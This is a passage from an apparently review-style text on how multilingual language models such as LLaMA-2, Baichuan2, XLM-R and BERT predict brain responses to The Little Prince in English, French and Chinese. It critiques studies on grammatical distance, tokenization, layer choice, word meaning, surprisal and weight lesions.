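Each language's share of a model's training text explains which language the model predicts best, but not the order of the other two. According to MultiLingual's *Meta researchers share Llama 2, a safer, open-source large language model*, LLaMA-2's training text was 0.16 percent French and 0.13 percent Chinese, yet the model scored .70 for French listeners and .50 for Chinese listeners. It also predicted French listeners better than Baichuan2 predicted English listeners (.59), although Baichuan2's training text was about 55 percent Chinese and so probably contained far more than 0.16 percent English.

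The likely reason is that training on English helps with French, which shares an alphabet, thousands of words and much of its grammar with English. Chinese shares little of this. The help could come from grammar, but also from vocabulary or spelling alone.

Baichuan2's scores do not support grammatical distance as the cause. French is slightly closer to Chinese grammatically than English is, so grammatical distance predicts a higher score for French, but Baichuan2 scored .54 on French and .59 on English. The abstract of Guo and colleagues' paper nevertheless describes English as Baichuan2's worst language. The gap between the two scores is about one standard error and may be due to chance. If it is real, the simplest explanation is that Baichuan2 was trained on more English than French.

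### Three distances

To measure grammatical distance, Guo and colleagues used Grambank, a database that records 195 yes-or-no features of each language, such as whether it marks tense on the verb. The distance is the share of features on which two languages disagree:

$$d(A, B) = \frac{\text{number of features on which } A \text{ and } B \text{ differ}}{\text{number of features recorded for both}}$$

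The grammatical distance is 0.21 between English and French, 0.44 between French and Chinese, and 0.48 between English and Chinese. In a regression that also included training share, the English-trained models' scores fell as grammatical distance increased (coefficient −0.41, $p < 0.005$).

That p-value depends on counting each listener as a separate observation. But all 49 English listeners have the same distance from English, zero, and all 35 Chinese listeners have 0.48. More listeners would make each group's average more precise but add no new distances. The effect of distance therefore has to be estimated from three points, and a straight line fitted to three points has one residual degree of freedom, which leaves little to test the fit.

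Adding training share uses up the last one. For a single model, the regression becomes

$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{distance} + c \times \text{training share}$$

with three unknowns and three languages, so it fits any scores perfectly. With LLaMA-2's scores and MultiLingual's shares, the solution is $b = -0.74$ and $c$ almost zero, which would make grammar responsible for everything. If the French score had been .60 instead of .70, the solution would be $b = -0.37$ and $c = 0.19$. The standard error of the French score is about .06, so ordinary sampling noise could produce a change of that size. Guo and colleagues' own regression pools listeners and models, but it has the same three languages to work with.

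They acknowledge this and also report a more cautious test, which resamples whole languages instead of listeners and gives a 95 percent interval for the coefficient from −0.78 to −0.09, with $p = 0.031$. Even this test is too optimistic, because drawing three languages with replacement from a set of three gives only ten different combinations, however many draws are made. One draw in nine contains the same language three times and gives no information about distance. Two in three contain just two languages, and a line always fits two points perfectly. An exact test cannot reach significance, because three scores can be in only six orders, so even a perfect decline with distance has a one-in-six chance of arising by luck.

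Another result has a puzzling sign. With distance held constant, the correlation between score and training share was −0.47, which taken literally means that predictions are worse for languages with more training text. This makes sense only if the variable measures how little of the text is in that language, which would also explain why the 0.89 correlation between distance and training data is positive. Guo and colleagues conclude from the −0.47 that training share matters more than distance, for which the corresponding figure was −0.34, but three languages are too few to rank the two.

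Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, took the internal direction a multilingual model uses to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in one language, added it to the model's vectors for another language, and measured how much the model's preference for correct sentences grew. Across 272 ordered pairs of 17 languages, the benefit was smaller for grammatically more distant languages ($p = 0.0006$) when the pairs were treated as independent. But each language appears in 32 pairs, and when Rahbar shuffled languages instead of pairs, the effect was no longer significant ($p = 0.155$).

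Languages that differ in grammar also differ in many other ways, and testing more languages would not remove this problem. English, French and Chinese fall in nearly the same order by sound system, family, geography and script, so a regression on any of these would give much the same result. The participants for each language also heard the story in a different laboratory. Guo and colleagues estimate that testing distance properly would take at least ten languages, and they recommend choosing ones with different writing systems.

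Another approach is to train the models from scratch on equal amounts of text. *Brain Score Tracks Shared Properties of Languages* (2026) trained one model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Russian. It then froze everything except the embedding layer and trained that on English, so that each model had an English vocabulary but kept the processing it had learned from its first language. When tested on brain recordings of people reading English, no two of the seven models differed significantly, although the English model should have predicted the recordings clearly better if either training language or grammar mattered much.

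The result is weaker evidence than it looks because the benchmark is not very sensitive to differences between models. In one of its two experiments, untrained models with random weights already scored well. Even after learning English vocabulary, only the Arabic and English models did significantly better there than the untrained ones. Because this experiment barely separates trained models from untrained ones, it would probably miss a difference between Korean and English training.

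### Weights fitted in another language

Guo and colleagues also tested weight transfer with XLM-R. English weights kept 73 percent of the English score when applied to French and 52 percent when applied to Chinese. These percentages use the English score as the baseline wherever English is involved. Dividing by the score that the test language gets with its own weights is a fairer comparison and gives slightly different figures:

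| Weights from | Tested on | Correlation | Percent, as published | Percent of the test language's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | .151 | 73 | 77 |
| French | English | .138 | 66 | 66 |
| English | Chinese | .109 | 52 | 57 |
| Chinese | English | .118 | 57 | 57 |
| Chinese | French | .102 | 53 | 52 |
| French | Chinese | .098 | 50 | 51 |

Weights transfer better between English and French than between either language and Chinese, on both baselines. XLM-R's ordinary scores are nearly equal across the three languages, so the model does not simply represent Chinese badly. Its Chinese embeddings predict Chinese listeners well with Chinese weights, but less well with English ones. As in any weight transfer, the loss could come from the model's embeddings or from the listeners' brains.

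De Varda and colleagues found almost no loss in transfer, but they had the easier task of predicting one network average with weights fitted on eleven languages. Part of the loss in Guo and colleagues' test comes from moving to new people, but that part should be about the same for French and Chinese listeners, so it does not explain the gap between them.

The models dominated by one language transferred worse than XLM-R. LLaMA-2 scored .85 on English. With weights fitted on English, it scored .52 on French and .31 on Chinese, compared with .62 and .47 for XLM-R. This agrees with the finding in the 21-language study that transfer works best in models that place translations close together.

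### Frontal and temporal areas

The decline with distance was steeper in some brain areas than in others. For the English-trained models, the slope was −0.76 in the inferior frontal cortex, which researchers often associate with grammar, and −0.33 in the posterior temporal cortex, which they associate more with word meaning. The frontal slope was 2.3 times as steep, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.8. Guo and colleagues infer that languages share meaning more than grammar, both in models and in brains.

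Each slope is fitted to only three points, so the interval has all the problems of the main analysis. LLaMA-2's own scores also show a smaller contrast between the two areas. In the inferior frontal cortex, it scored .80 for English, .58 for French and .32 for Chinese. In the posterior temporal cortex, the scores were .91, .78 and .59, in the same order. Straight lines fitted to these scores have slopes of about −1.0 and −0.67, a ratio of 1.5.

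Baichuan2 shows the same contrast in the opposite direction. From Chinese to English listeners, its score fell from .79 to .41 in the inferior frontal cortex and from .90 to .68 in the posterior temporal cortex. In both directions, the score falls more in the frontal area when the model is weak in the listener's language. Frontal responses may depend more on grammar, but it is equally possible that the frontal signal is harder to predict, so a weaker model fails there first. Guo and colleagues also raise this second possibility.

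They also suggest that the inferior frontal cortex works harder when people process a language that is not their dominant one. That does not fit the design, because everyone heard their native language and every model predicted the same brain responses.

The best evidence for a real difference between areas comes from XLM-R, whose overall scores are nearly equal. In the posterior temporal cortex it scored .89 for English, .88 for Chinese and .87 for French. In the inferior frontal cortex it scored .78 for English, .73 for French and .64 for Chinese, an order that matches grammatical distance. The dominance of one language in the training data is a less obvious explanation here, although XLM-R has also seen more English than Chinese.

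### Words in pieces

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, keeping common words whole and breaking up rare ones. A tokenizer built mainly from English text has few Chinese pieces in its vocabulary, so it splits Chinese words into many small pieces. XLM-R's tokenizer produces 2.4 pieces per word for the Chinese *Little Prince* and 1.4 for the English one. LLaMA-2's produces 3.8 pieces per Chinese word and 1.3 per English word. Most Chinese words are one or two characters long, so LLaMA-2 must often receive a single character in several pieces.

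Guo and colleagues found that the layer that best predicts brain responses comes later for Chinese than for English or French. In XLM-R, the average prediction curves peak at layer 15 for English and French and at layer 18 for Chinese, and a regression puts the shift at 1.8 layers. Tokenization may explain part of this, because a model has to reassemble a word from its pieces before it can represent what the word means, and this may take extra layers. When the researchers added the number of pieces per word to the regression, the shift fell to 0.7 layers, so tokenization accounts for up to about 60 percent of it. They call this an upper bound, because languages with more pieces per word may also convey more information per word, and the regression cannot separate the two effects.

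Baichuan2 seems to confirm the tokenization explanation but also complicates it. Its tokenizer, built with Chinese in mind, splits Chinese into 1.6 tokens per word and English into 1.4, so tokenization alone would predict a slightly later peak for Chinese. The Chinese peak instead came earlier, at layer 18.1 against 19.8 for English. Both LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 peak earlier in the language they handle best, so familiarity with a language may explain part of the effect that the regression attributes to tokenization.

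The peaks may also be unreliable. Using multilingual BERT on the same recordings, Yang and colleagues found that most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in most brain regions. The preferred layer was fairly stable within each language, but its stability in a given region in one language did not predict its stability there in another (correlations of .001 to .022). When a curve is nearly flat, small differences determine where it peaks, so a shift of one or two layers is weak evidence that brains process Chinese differently.

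Baichuan2 provides clearer evidence about the scores than about the layers. It splits words into about as many pieces in English, Chinese and French (1.4, 1.6 and 1.6 per word), yet it scores far lower on English and French than on Chinese. Splitting words into many pieces may contribute to LLaMA-2's low score on Chinese, but a model can score badly in a language without such fine splitting.

### The disagreement over LLaMA-2

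Another study does not report LLaMA-2's low Chinese score, which is half of the reversal. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the same recordings and six models, two of them versions of LLaMA-2, to study the effect of disabling parts of a model. They describe the intact models' performance in the language network as "broadly comparable" across English, French and Chinese. French was the weakest language in several areas, whereas Guo and colleagues' LLaMA-2 was weakest on Chinese.

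The phrase may describe a different quantity. Cui and colleagues' summary averages over LLaMA-2, the Qwen models (trained mainly on English and Chinese text) and the Mistral models (from a French company that emphasises European languages). Strengths in different languages could cancel out in that average. Their maps of the cortex also include only voxels that the model predicts significantly in all three languages, so they leave out voxels where a model fails on Chinese.

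Dividing by the noise ceiling does not explain the difference, even though Cui and colleagues report plain correlations. Guo and colleagues' ceilings are nearly equal for the three languages, and the gap already appears in LLaMA-2's plain correlations, which are .213 for English and .117 for Chinese.

The choice of layer is a better candidate. Guo and colleagues used the best-performing layer, while Cui and colleagues used only the last one, which in this kind of model prepares the next-word prediction. If LLaMA-2's advantage in English is largest in the middle layers, using only the last layer would miss some of it. Yang and colleagues' nearly flat curves across layers are evidence against a large effect, but they come mostly from BERT. In Mistral, the only model of LLaMA-2's size they tested, the layers differed more, though only in limited areas.

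How a study handles word pieces may matter more for Chinese than for English. Guo and colleagues represent each word by its last piece, while Cui and colleagues average all the pieces that fall within a scan. The choice makes little difference for an English word of one or two pieces, but when a Chinese word is split into four, the last piece may be a fragment of a character, and averaging could recover information from the others.

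It is also possible that Guo and colleagues' Chinese score is too low. They put LLaMA-2's training text at about 2 trillion tokens, so if 0.13 percent of that is Chinese, the model was trained on about 2.6 billion Chinese tokens. *From Language to Cognition* reports that brain scores level off after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, whatever the size of the model. This makes a respectable Chinese score plausible, though the finding may not hold for a language that makes up a tiny share of the training text, especially one that appears in fragments.

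Scores on these recordings depend heavily on how researchers process them. For multilingual BERT, Guo and colleagues report plain correlations of .15 to .17, while Yang and colleagues report an average of at most .038 in any brain network. The two studies used different regions and preprocessing, but this fourfold gap for the same model and listeners is larger than the twofold gap between LLaMA-2's English and Chinese scores. Guo's and Cui's groups have both published their code, so researchers could run LLaMA-2 through both procedures, changing the layer and the handling of word pieces one at a time.

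## Whether word meaning alone explains the match

If an encoding model predicted brain responses only from the meanings of single words, it could transfer between languages simply because a translation mostly names the same people, things and actions as the original. Chen's results from bilingual readers are some evidence for this, because weights carried over between their languages even with static embeddings. Yang and colleagues accept that language models match brain responses in English, Mandarin and French listeners to *The Little Prince*. They conclude that the match probably comes from information that every layer of a model preserves, much of it the meaning of words. If so, a high brain score is poor evidence that models and brains process language by the same steps.

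### The same areas in three languages

Yang and colleagues divided each brain into 416 regions and averaged the recording within each. Sixteen are structures beneath the cortex, such as the amygdala, and the other 400 cover the cortex and belong to seven large networks. The cortex has a volume of roughly 500 cubic centimetres, so each cortical region contains about twenty of the scanner's voxels.

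They compared their main model, multilingual BERT, with three unilingual BERTs and with fastText, the static embeddings that Chen used. They also ran two causal models, GPT-2 and Mistral, to check that the results were not specific to BERT. They fitted and tested every model within a single language, so the study did not test transfer across languages. Its evidence about languages is that models fitted separately in each language predict activity well in the same brain areas.

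Those places include temporal, inferior frontal and inferior parietal areas, the posterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex, and the amygdala. The overlap looks large on the maps, but Yang and colleagues don't count the shared regions, so it is hard to compare with chance. If 250 of the 416 regions were significant in each language, about 90 would be significant in all three even if the maps were unrelated. Some regions that look specific to one language may also have just missed the threshold in another, most likely in French, which had the fewest listeners. The supplement reports correlations between the maps of each pair of languages, but it averages their absolute values, so a negative correlation counts as agreement.

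The scores are tiny. For English listeners and the last layer of multilingual BERT, the average was 0.026 in the default-mode network, 0.013 in the visual network and 0.006 in the limbic network. The default-mode network scored highest at every layer, and removing any single region did not change that. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a gradient from sensory networks to those that integrate meaning over longer stretches. The rest of the ranking fits this less well, since the visual network came third of seven even though participants were listening to a story.

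They also report that the highest scores for single regions were in the primary auditory cortex. This is a strange result if word meaning drives the match. A text-only model has no access to sound, although its embeddings can still reflect the pace of speech.

### Layers and brain areas

Several earlier studies found that the first layers of a language model best predict areas that process sound, and deeper layers best predict areas that process meaning. Antonello, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations*, took 100 sets of features, including word embeddings and the layers of language and translation models, and measured how well each could be reconstructed from the others. The main axis of similarity ran from word embeddings and early layers to deeper layers. They then compared how well the two ends of this axis predicted each voxel.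 The early end tended to predict the auditory cortex better. The deep end had its largest advantage in the angular gyrus and the precuneus, which other work places at the top of the language hierarchy.

Yang and colleagues found no such order. The best layers were early ones in the superior temporal cortex for Mandarin, in frontal regions for English and in occipital regions for French. For GPT-2, only 5 of the 66 pairs of layers differed anywhere, each in a single region. With a 5 percent error rate per pair, about three would differ by chance. Mistral's layers differed more, with about a quarter of its 496 pairs differing in at least one region. Layers 1 and 14 differed in 58 regions, or 14 percent.

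Yang and colleagues found that, in all three languages, the embeddings of BERT layers became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. The brain scores, however, barely changed from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues favour the explanation that the scores depend on something all the layers retain. Another possible explanation is that their test is too weak to detect the differences.

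The amount of data makes the second explanation plausible. Antonello and colleagues had about five hours of stories per person, or 9,189 scans, and tested on a story that each person heard five times. The Little Prince listeners supplied about 2,500 training scans and heard everything only once. Even with their better data, Antonello and colleagues could not reliably tell neighbouring layers apart. Their measure also uses the whole pattern of scores across 100 sets of features instead of a single best layer.

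### Static against contextual embeddings

Comparing static and contextual embeddings is the most direct test of the role of word meaning. Multilingual BERT allows a clean comparison because the static embeddings in its input layer are the same size as the contextual embeddings in its later layers. The scores below are averages over all 416 regions for English listeners.

| Embeddings | Context | Average score |
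|---|---|---|
| fastText | No | 0.0197 |
| Multilingual BERT, input layer | No | 0.0157 |
| Multilingual BERT, layer 12 | Yes | 0.0141 |
| Multilingual BERT, layer 12, with five delayed copies | Yes | 0.0076 |

FastText beat the last layer of BERT by 0.0056, but most of that gap (0.0040) is between two static embeddings, so context doesn't explain it. FastText may do better because it has 300 columns and BERT has 768. The last row of the table shows how much extra columns can lower the score. For the other rows, Yang and colleagues assumed one standard shape for the blood response. For the last row, they estimated the shape by regression on five delayed copies of the embeddings. This meant fitting five times as many weights, and the score fell by almost half. That drop is larger than any difference between static and contextual embeddings in the study.

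The gap between the input layer and layer 12 is smaller still, and the evidence for it is weaker than the statistics suggest. One of the tests treats the 416 regions of a brain as nearly independent observations. When comparing two ways of modelling the blood response, Yang and colleagues report both this test ($z = 20.2$) and an ordinary one with a single value per listener ($t = 2.9$), so the first statistic is about seven times as large. The same test gives $z = 4.5$ for the input layer's lead over layer 12. If it exaggerates that lead by as much, the real figure is about 0.65, well within chance. No single region showed a significant difference, although the closest just missed the threshold ($p = 0.054$ after correction). FastText's lead over the input layer is better supported, with 24 significant regions, all in FastText's favour.

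Two sets of features can score equally well while carrying different information. Variance partitioning tests for this by fitting three regressions: one on the static embeddings ($S$), one on the contextual embeddings ($C$) and one on both together. If $R^2$ is the share of variance that each explains on held-out data, then

$$\text{added by context} = R^2_{SC} - R^2_{S}, \qquad \text{shared} = R^2_{S} + R^2_{C} - R^2_{SC}$$

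Suppose static and contextual embeddings each explain 3 percent of the variance alone and 4 percent together. Each set then explains 1 percent that the other does not, and the remaining 2 percent is shared. If the two sets held the same information, the joint regression would explain only 3 percent.

Yang and colleagues found that contextual embeddings explain some variance that BERT's input layer does not, but this did not give them a broad advantage in the higher-order areas, where one would expect context to matter most. The joint regression has twice as many columns, which in recordings this short can lower its score and hide part of what context adds. Contextual embeddings also differ from static ones in ways unrelated to meaning, such as encoding a word's position in its sentence, so some of the variance they add may not reflect contextual meaning.

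### Altering the text

An experiment on English readers had already pointed to word meaning as an explanation for the match. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, used brain recordings of ten people reading 627 sentences. They fitted an encoding model with GPT-2 XL embeddings of the original sentences, then tested it with embeddings of altered English sentences against the same brain data.

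| Text given to the model at test | Score in the language network |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| Words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Content words only | 0.28 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only | 0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.01 |

Reversing a sentence destroys its grammar but lowered the score by only about a quarter, while removing the content words lowered it by 83 percent. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the content of the words contributes most and grammar much less. But a quarter is not negligible. GPT-2 XL also processed the reversed words together, so each embedding still reflected the words around it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of word order, which is only part of the effect of context.

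The paraphrases shared on average fewer than half their words with the originals, yet they scored higher than the originals with their words in reverse order. This could mean that the score depends on the meaning of the whole sentence, or that the substituted words, such as "vegetation" and "plants", have similar embeddings. A translation is a paraphrase that shares almost no words with the original, so the same ambiguity affects every cross-language experiment.

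### Surprisal

Kauf and colleagues also found that the alterations that lowered the brain score most made the text harder for the model to predict. Prediction is an older explanation of the match. If brains, like language models, constantly anticipate the next word, the two might come to resemble each other for that reason. The measure is surprisal,

$$s(w) = -\log p(w \mid \text{context})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word. With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69 and a word with a probability of one in a hundred has 4.6. Perplexity, on which de Varda and colleagues compared their models, is the exponential of the average surprisal.

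Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tried to separate prediction from the other possible explanations of the match. They used three versions of GPT-2 and brain recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Scrambling the words in each 20-word window lowers the brain score without changing what the individual words mean, so the loss must come from worse prediction or from the way words combine. To control for prediction as well, they trained GPT-2 further on other parts of the chapter, stopping when scrambling hurt its next-word prediction as much as it had hurt the original model's. If scrambling still lowered the two models' brain scores by different amounts, neither word meaning nor prediction could explain the difference.

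A difference remained in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, and Merlin and Toneva suggest that it reflects the combination of words. Their argument depends on brain scores rising linearly with prediction accuracy, and in their data the two correlated at 0.61. The difference was smaller in larger models, which they attribute to the small amount of text available for the further training.

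If prediction explained the match, the layers that predict words best should have the highest brain scores. Yang and colleagues hid each word of the story in turn from multilingual BERT and calculated its surprisal (how improbable the word was) at each layer. Surprisal fell through the layers and dropped sharply at the last one, but the last layer did not have the highest brain score. Part of the sharp drop is probably an artefact, because they turned every layer's embeddings into probabilities with a step that BERT had learned only for its last layer.

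Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, avoided this by fitting a separate conversion for each layer. In all six language models they tested, surprisal was lowest at the last layer, while brain scores peaked 40 to 70 percent of the way through the model. The two studies agree on this point, so surprisal does not explain why middle layers score highest.

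### Intrinsic dimension

The studies disagree about a second measure. A layer of BERT gives each word 768 numbers, but the embeddings may vary in far fewer independent ways, just as a crumpled sheet of paper fills a three-dimensional box while remaining a two-dimensional surface. The number of independent ways is the intrinsic dimension. Yang and colleagues estimated it from each word's distances to its nearest neighbour ($r_1$) and second-nearest neighbour ($r_2$) among the embeddings. With $N$ words, the estimate is

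$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \left( r_{i,2} / r_{i,1} \right)}$$

The formula works because a space of many dimensions has much more room at slightly larger distances, so the second neighbour is hardly further away than the first. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, but in ten dimensions it is only about 7 percent further.

In multilingual BERT, the intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10 and did not follow the brain scores. In the six language models that Cheng and colleagues tested, it did follow them. Across layers, its rank correlation with fMRI scores was 0.88, against −0.63 for surprisal. In a regression on both measures that also included their speech models, surprisal no longer had an effect, while a layer with an intrinsic dimension one standard deviation higher scored 0.63 standard deviations higher. Training the models further to predict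 brain responses also raised their intrinsic dimension.

Differences in the data probably account for much of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues had about 20 hours of stories from each of three people, and tested on stories that those people heard five or ten times. This leaves so little noise that the differences between layers are clear enough to compare with another measure. Yang and colleagues' curve is nearly flat and its shape is uncertain. They call it U-shaped but also say that the middle layers predict best. No measure that changes much from layer to layer could follow such a curve closely. The models matter too, since the smallest Pythia model that Cheng and colleagues tested showed only a weak, non-significant correlation of 0.33. Yang and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that intrinsic dimension does not explain multilingual BERT's scores on these recordings,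 but weak evidence against that explanation for other models and recordings.

Even where the correlation holds, intrinsic dimension does not show what the extra dimensions represent. A layer that varies in more ways gives a regression more variation to use in its predictions, whatever that variation represents. Cheng and colleagues argue that the extra dimensions represent abstract meaning, because in their models the layers with the highest dimension are also where complex linguistic features build up.

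### Slow recordings and older models

fMRI itself may make static and contextual embeddings look alike. Each scan reflects several words, so the regression receives the sum of their embeddings. If "cold" arrives together with "snow" and "wind", the sum already differs from the one for "cold" with "cough" and "fever". The slow signal gives static embeddings a crude form of context. Antonello and colleagues came across a striking case of this blurring. The static embedding of the next word predicted brain responses almost exactly as the embedding of the current word did.

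Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used magnetoencephalography recordings, which are fast enough to follow single words, from three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They predicted the language-model embeddings from the brain signal at each moment around a word, the reverse of the usual regression, and found when each of nine layers matched best. Early layers matched the brain best soon after the word began, and deeper layers did so later. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99.

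Much of this depends on context and model size. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the correlation between depth and timing was 0.19 without context, which is not significant, and 0.93 with 1,000 words of context. Most of the gain came from the first 50 words. The strength of the match also rose with context, though it tracked context less closely. Among eight Pythia models that differ only in size, the correlation between depth and timing rose from 0.44 for the smallest, which is not significant, to 0.96 for the largest.

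BERT matched the brain signal about as well as the other models but showed the order of layers much less clearly. A model like BERT, which uses later words to represent earlier ones, is thus a poor choice for finding this order, and most of the evidence in Yang and colleagues' study comes from BERT models. Layers differed most in Mistral, their largest model.

Raugel and colleagues' correlations each rest on only nine layers, and neighbouring layers resemble one another, so 0.99 is less impressive than it looks. They also averaged over only three people. Still, their results suggest how both sides can be partly right. The match was already fairly strong at the first layers they tested, as one would expect if word meaning accounts for much of the score. The contributions of context and depth showed up mainly in the timing, which fMRI cannot resolve.

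None of these experiments compares static and contextual embeddings in transfer between languages. The Little Prince recordings could be used for this comparison, but a faithful translation preserves both the meanings of the words and the way they combine, so successful transfer with contextual embeddings would not show which of the two was responsible. Shuffling the words of the Chinese text before applying the English weights would help, because transfer based on word meaning alone should still work.

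## Disabling and reading shared components inside multilingual models

Most of the experiments described so far use a trained language model's embeddings to predict brain recordings, then correlate the predictions with the recordings. A match found this way could depend on almost any part of the model. Damaging one part and checking whether the match survives can narrow this down. Cui and colleagues set small groups of weights to zero ("computational lesions") and used the Little Prince recordings to measure how much worse the damaged models predicted the responses of English, Chinese and French listeners.

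### Choosing the weights

They used two sizes each of LLaMA-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. To find out which weights matter for a language, they trained each model further on novels in that language, such as *Jane Eyre* for English and *Les Misérables* for French. At every training step, the procedure computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the model's prediction error would change if that weight changed slightly. The importance of weight $\theta_i$ for language $L$ is

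$$I_L(\theta_i) = |\theta_i| \, \big( |g_{i,1}| + |g_{i,2}| + \dots + |g_{i,n}| \big)$$

where $g_{i,t}$ is the weight's gradient at step $t$ of the training on text in that language and $n$ is the number of steps. A weight of 0.5 with gradients of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 over three steps scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

The method comes from *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which explains why it multiplies the two quantities. If the error changes by $g$ for each unit of change in a weight, then reducing the weight from $\theta$ to zero changes the error by about $g\theta$. This estimate avoids having to remove the weights one at a time, which would take a separate run of the model for each of several billion weights. But it only approximates the effect of removing a single weight, and doesn't predict what happens when millions are removed at once.

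To find the weights that matter for every language, Cui and colleagues added the three scores together:

$$I_{\text{core}} = I_{\text{Chinese}} + I_{\text{English}} + I_{\text{French}}$$

They describe the highest-scoring weights as consistently important across languages, but summing a weight's scores across the three languages does not guarantee that. A weight with scores of 9, 0 and 0 outranks one with scores of 2, 2 and 2, although only the second is important for all three languages. Ranking weights by their lowest score would have been a stricter test of sharing.

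To find weights specific to one language, they converted each score to a rank between 0 and 1, then subtracted the higher of a weight's ranks in the other two languages from its rank in that language. A weight that ranks at 0.99 for English, 0.70 for French and 0.60 for Chinese gets an English-specific score of 0.29. A weight that ranks at 0.99 for all three gets zero, so this set leaves out weights that are important for all three languages. It can include weights of moderate importance, since ranks of 0.55, 0.12 and 0.10 give a score of 0.43.

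The novels differ in age as well as language. The Chinese texts include *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, which is centuries older than *L'Étranger*, one of the French texts. Some of the "Chinese-specific" weights may therefore be specific to old literary prose.

Cui and colleagues then zeroed the top 1 percent of each set, taking the same share from every layer and type of component so that the damage was not concentrated in one layer. This removes tens of millions of weights from a model with 7 billion parameters. For each damaged model, they extracted the embeddings from the last layer and fitted encoding models as usual.

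### The effect on brain scores

Removing the core set lowered the correlation between predicted and measured responses by 60.32 percent on average across the whole brain. In a voxel with exactly that drop, the variance explained would fall by 84 percent. The drop was larger for English and Chinese listeners than for French listeners.

The core lesion also changed the embeddings. In the intact Qwen2.5-7B, words from the three languages formed separate clusters at the last layer. Cui and colleagues measured this separation with the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 when items lie much closer to their own cluster than to any other and near 0 when the clusters overlap. The lesion reduced it from 0.43 to 0.06. In all three languages, classifiers trained on the embeddings also became worse at recovering properties of a sentence, such as its length or the depth of its grammatical structure.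 Performance fell most on two tasks that depend on how a sentence is put together.

Cui and colleagues conclude that a small set of weights shared by the three languages supports both the model's handling of language and its match with the brain. The results show that the model needs these weights, but it could need them for reasons that have little to do with what the languages share.

### A model that no longer works

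The core lesion raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on English Wikipedia text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that assigned equal probability to each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen2.5's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model does worse than that because it gives high probabilities to the wrong tokens. It can no longer predict text, and it would be surprising if its embeddings still predicted brain responses well.

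The damaged model kept about 40 percent of its brain score even though it predicted text worse than uniform guessing. It still receives the right words at the right times, so its embeddings can reflect the pace of speech and perhaps which words occur. Guo and colleagues' result suggests the same, since GPT-2 reached a third of the noise ceiling on Chinese text that it could hardly process.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that two results make general damage a less plausible explanation. One is that the losses were concentrated in temporal and inferior frontal areas that respond to language. But any kind of damage would probably produce this pattern, because the intact models predicted these areas best, and a score near zero has little room to fall.

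The other is a comparison with models from which they removed randomly chosen weights. This shows whether removing so many weights is harmful in itself, but it doesn't damage the model equally. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' perplexity figures for LLaMA-2-7B in four languages, which show how different the two kinds of damage are.

| Weights set to zero | Russian | Ukrainian | Arabic | Spanish |
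|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 | 9.4 | 6.8 | 17.1 |
| Random 3 percent | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 19.0 |
| Top 3 percent for six languages combined | 170,777 | 120,720 | 127,208 | 51,941 |
| Russian-specific weights | 41.4 | 22.6 | 7.1 | 17.9 |

A random lesion leaves the model working almost as before, so its brain scores should hardly change, whatever role the core weights play. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish losing something that languages share from losing the ability to process text.

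Very small changes can do similar damage. Zhang and colleagues reset one of LLaMA-2-13B's 13 billion parameters, and the model's perplexity rose from 5.9 to 83,224. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed a few weights that earlier work had identified in five models. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five, and in OLMo-7B it went from 9.6 to 42,024. In five other models, including a small Qwen2.5, they chose the weights by size alone, and removing them had no measurable effect. A handful of weights in the core set might therefore be responsible for much of the collapse. Zhang and colleagues checked this in LLaMA-2-13B by leaving the two most sensitive dimensions intact. The damage was usually smaller but could still be severe, so a few extreme weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

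The perplexity figure may exaggerate how much a model has lost. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) notes that perplexity is very sensitive to local damage because it is an exponential. After the few weights it identifies were removed, OLMo-7B's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent, where guessing gives about 25. But Cui and colleagues' classifiers, which read the embeddings directly, also did worse, so the damage in their models extended beyond the final step of choosing a word.

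Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a collapse in a model's performance reveals little about where the model stores what it has learned. They removed the most important 1 percent of weights from LLaMA-2-7B, which raised its perplexity on English text to 4.2 million. After they trained the damaged model on 2,000 samples of Chinese, its perplexity on English fell to 14.4, close to the 14.0 of a model that had lost only its least important weights.

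Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the core region rebuilding its ability to handle many languages. But a model can't learn English from 2,000 Chinese texts, so most of its knowledge of English must have survived in the other 99 percent of its weights, but the lesion had made it unusable. When the researchers held the removed weights at zero during the retraining, the model recovered its Chinese, but its English perplexity was still above 5,000 after 200,000 samples. The removed weights are clearly needed, though they may help the model use its knowledge more than they store shared meaning.

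### Lesions that would settle more

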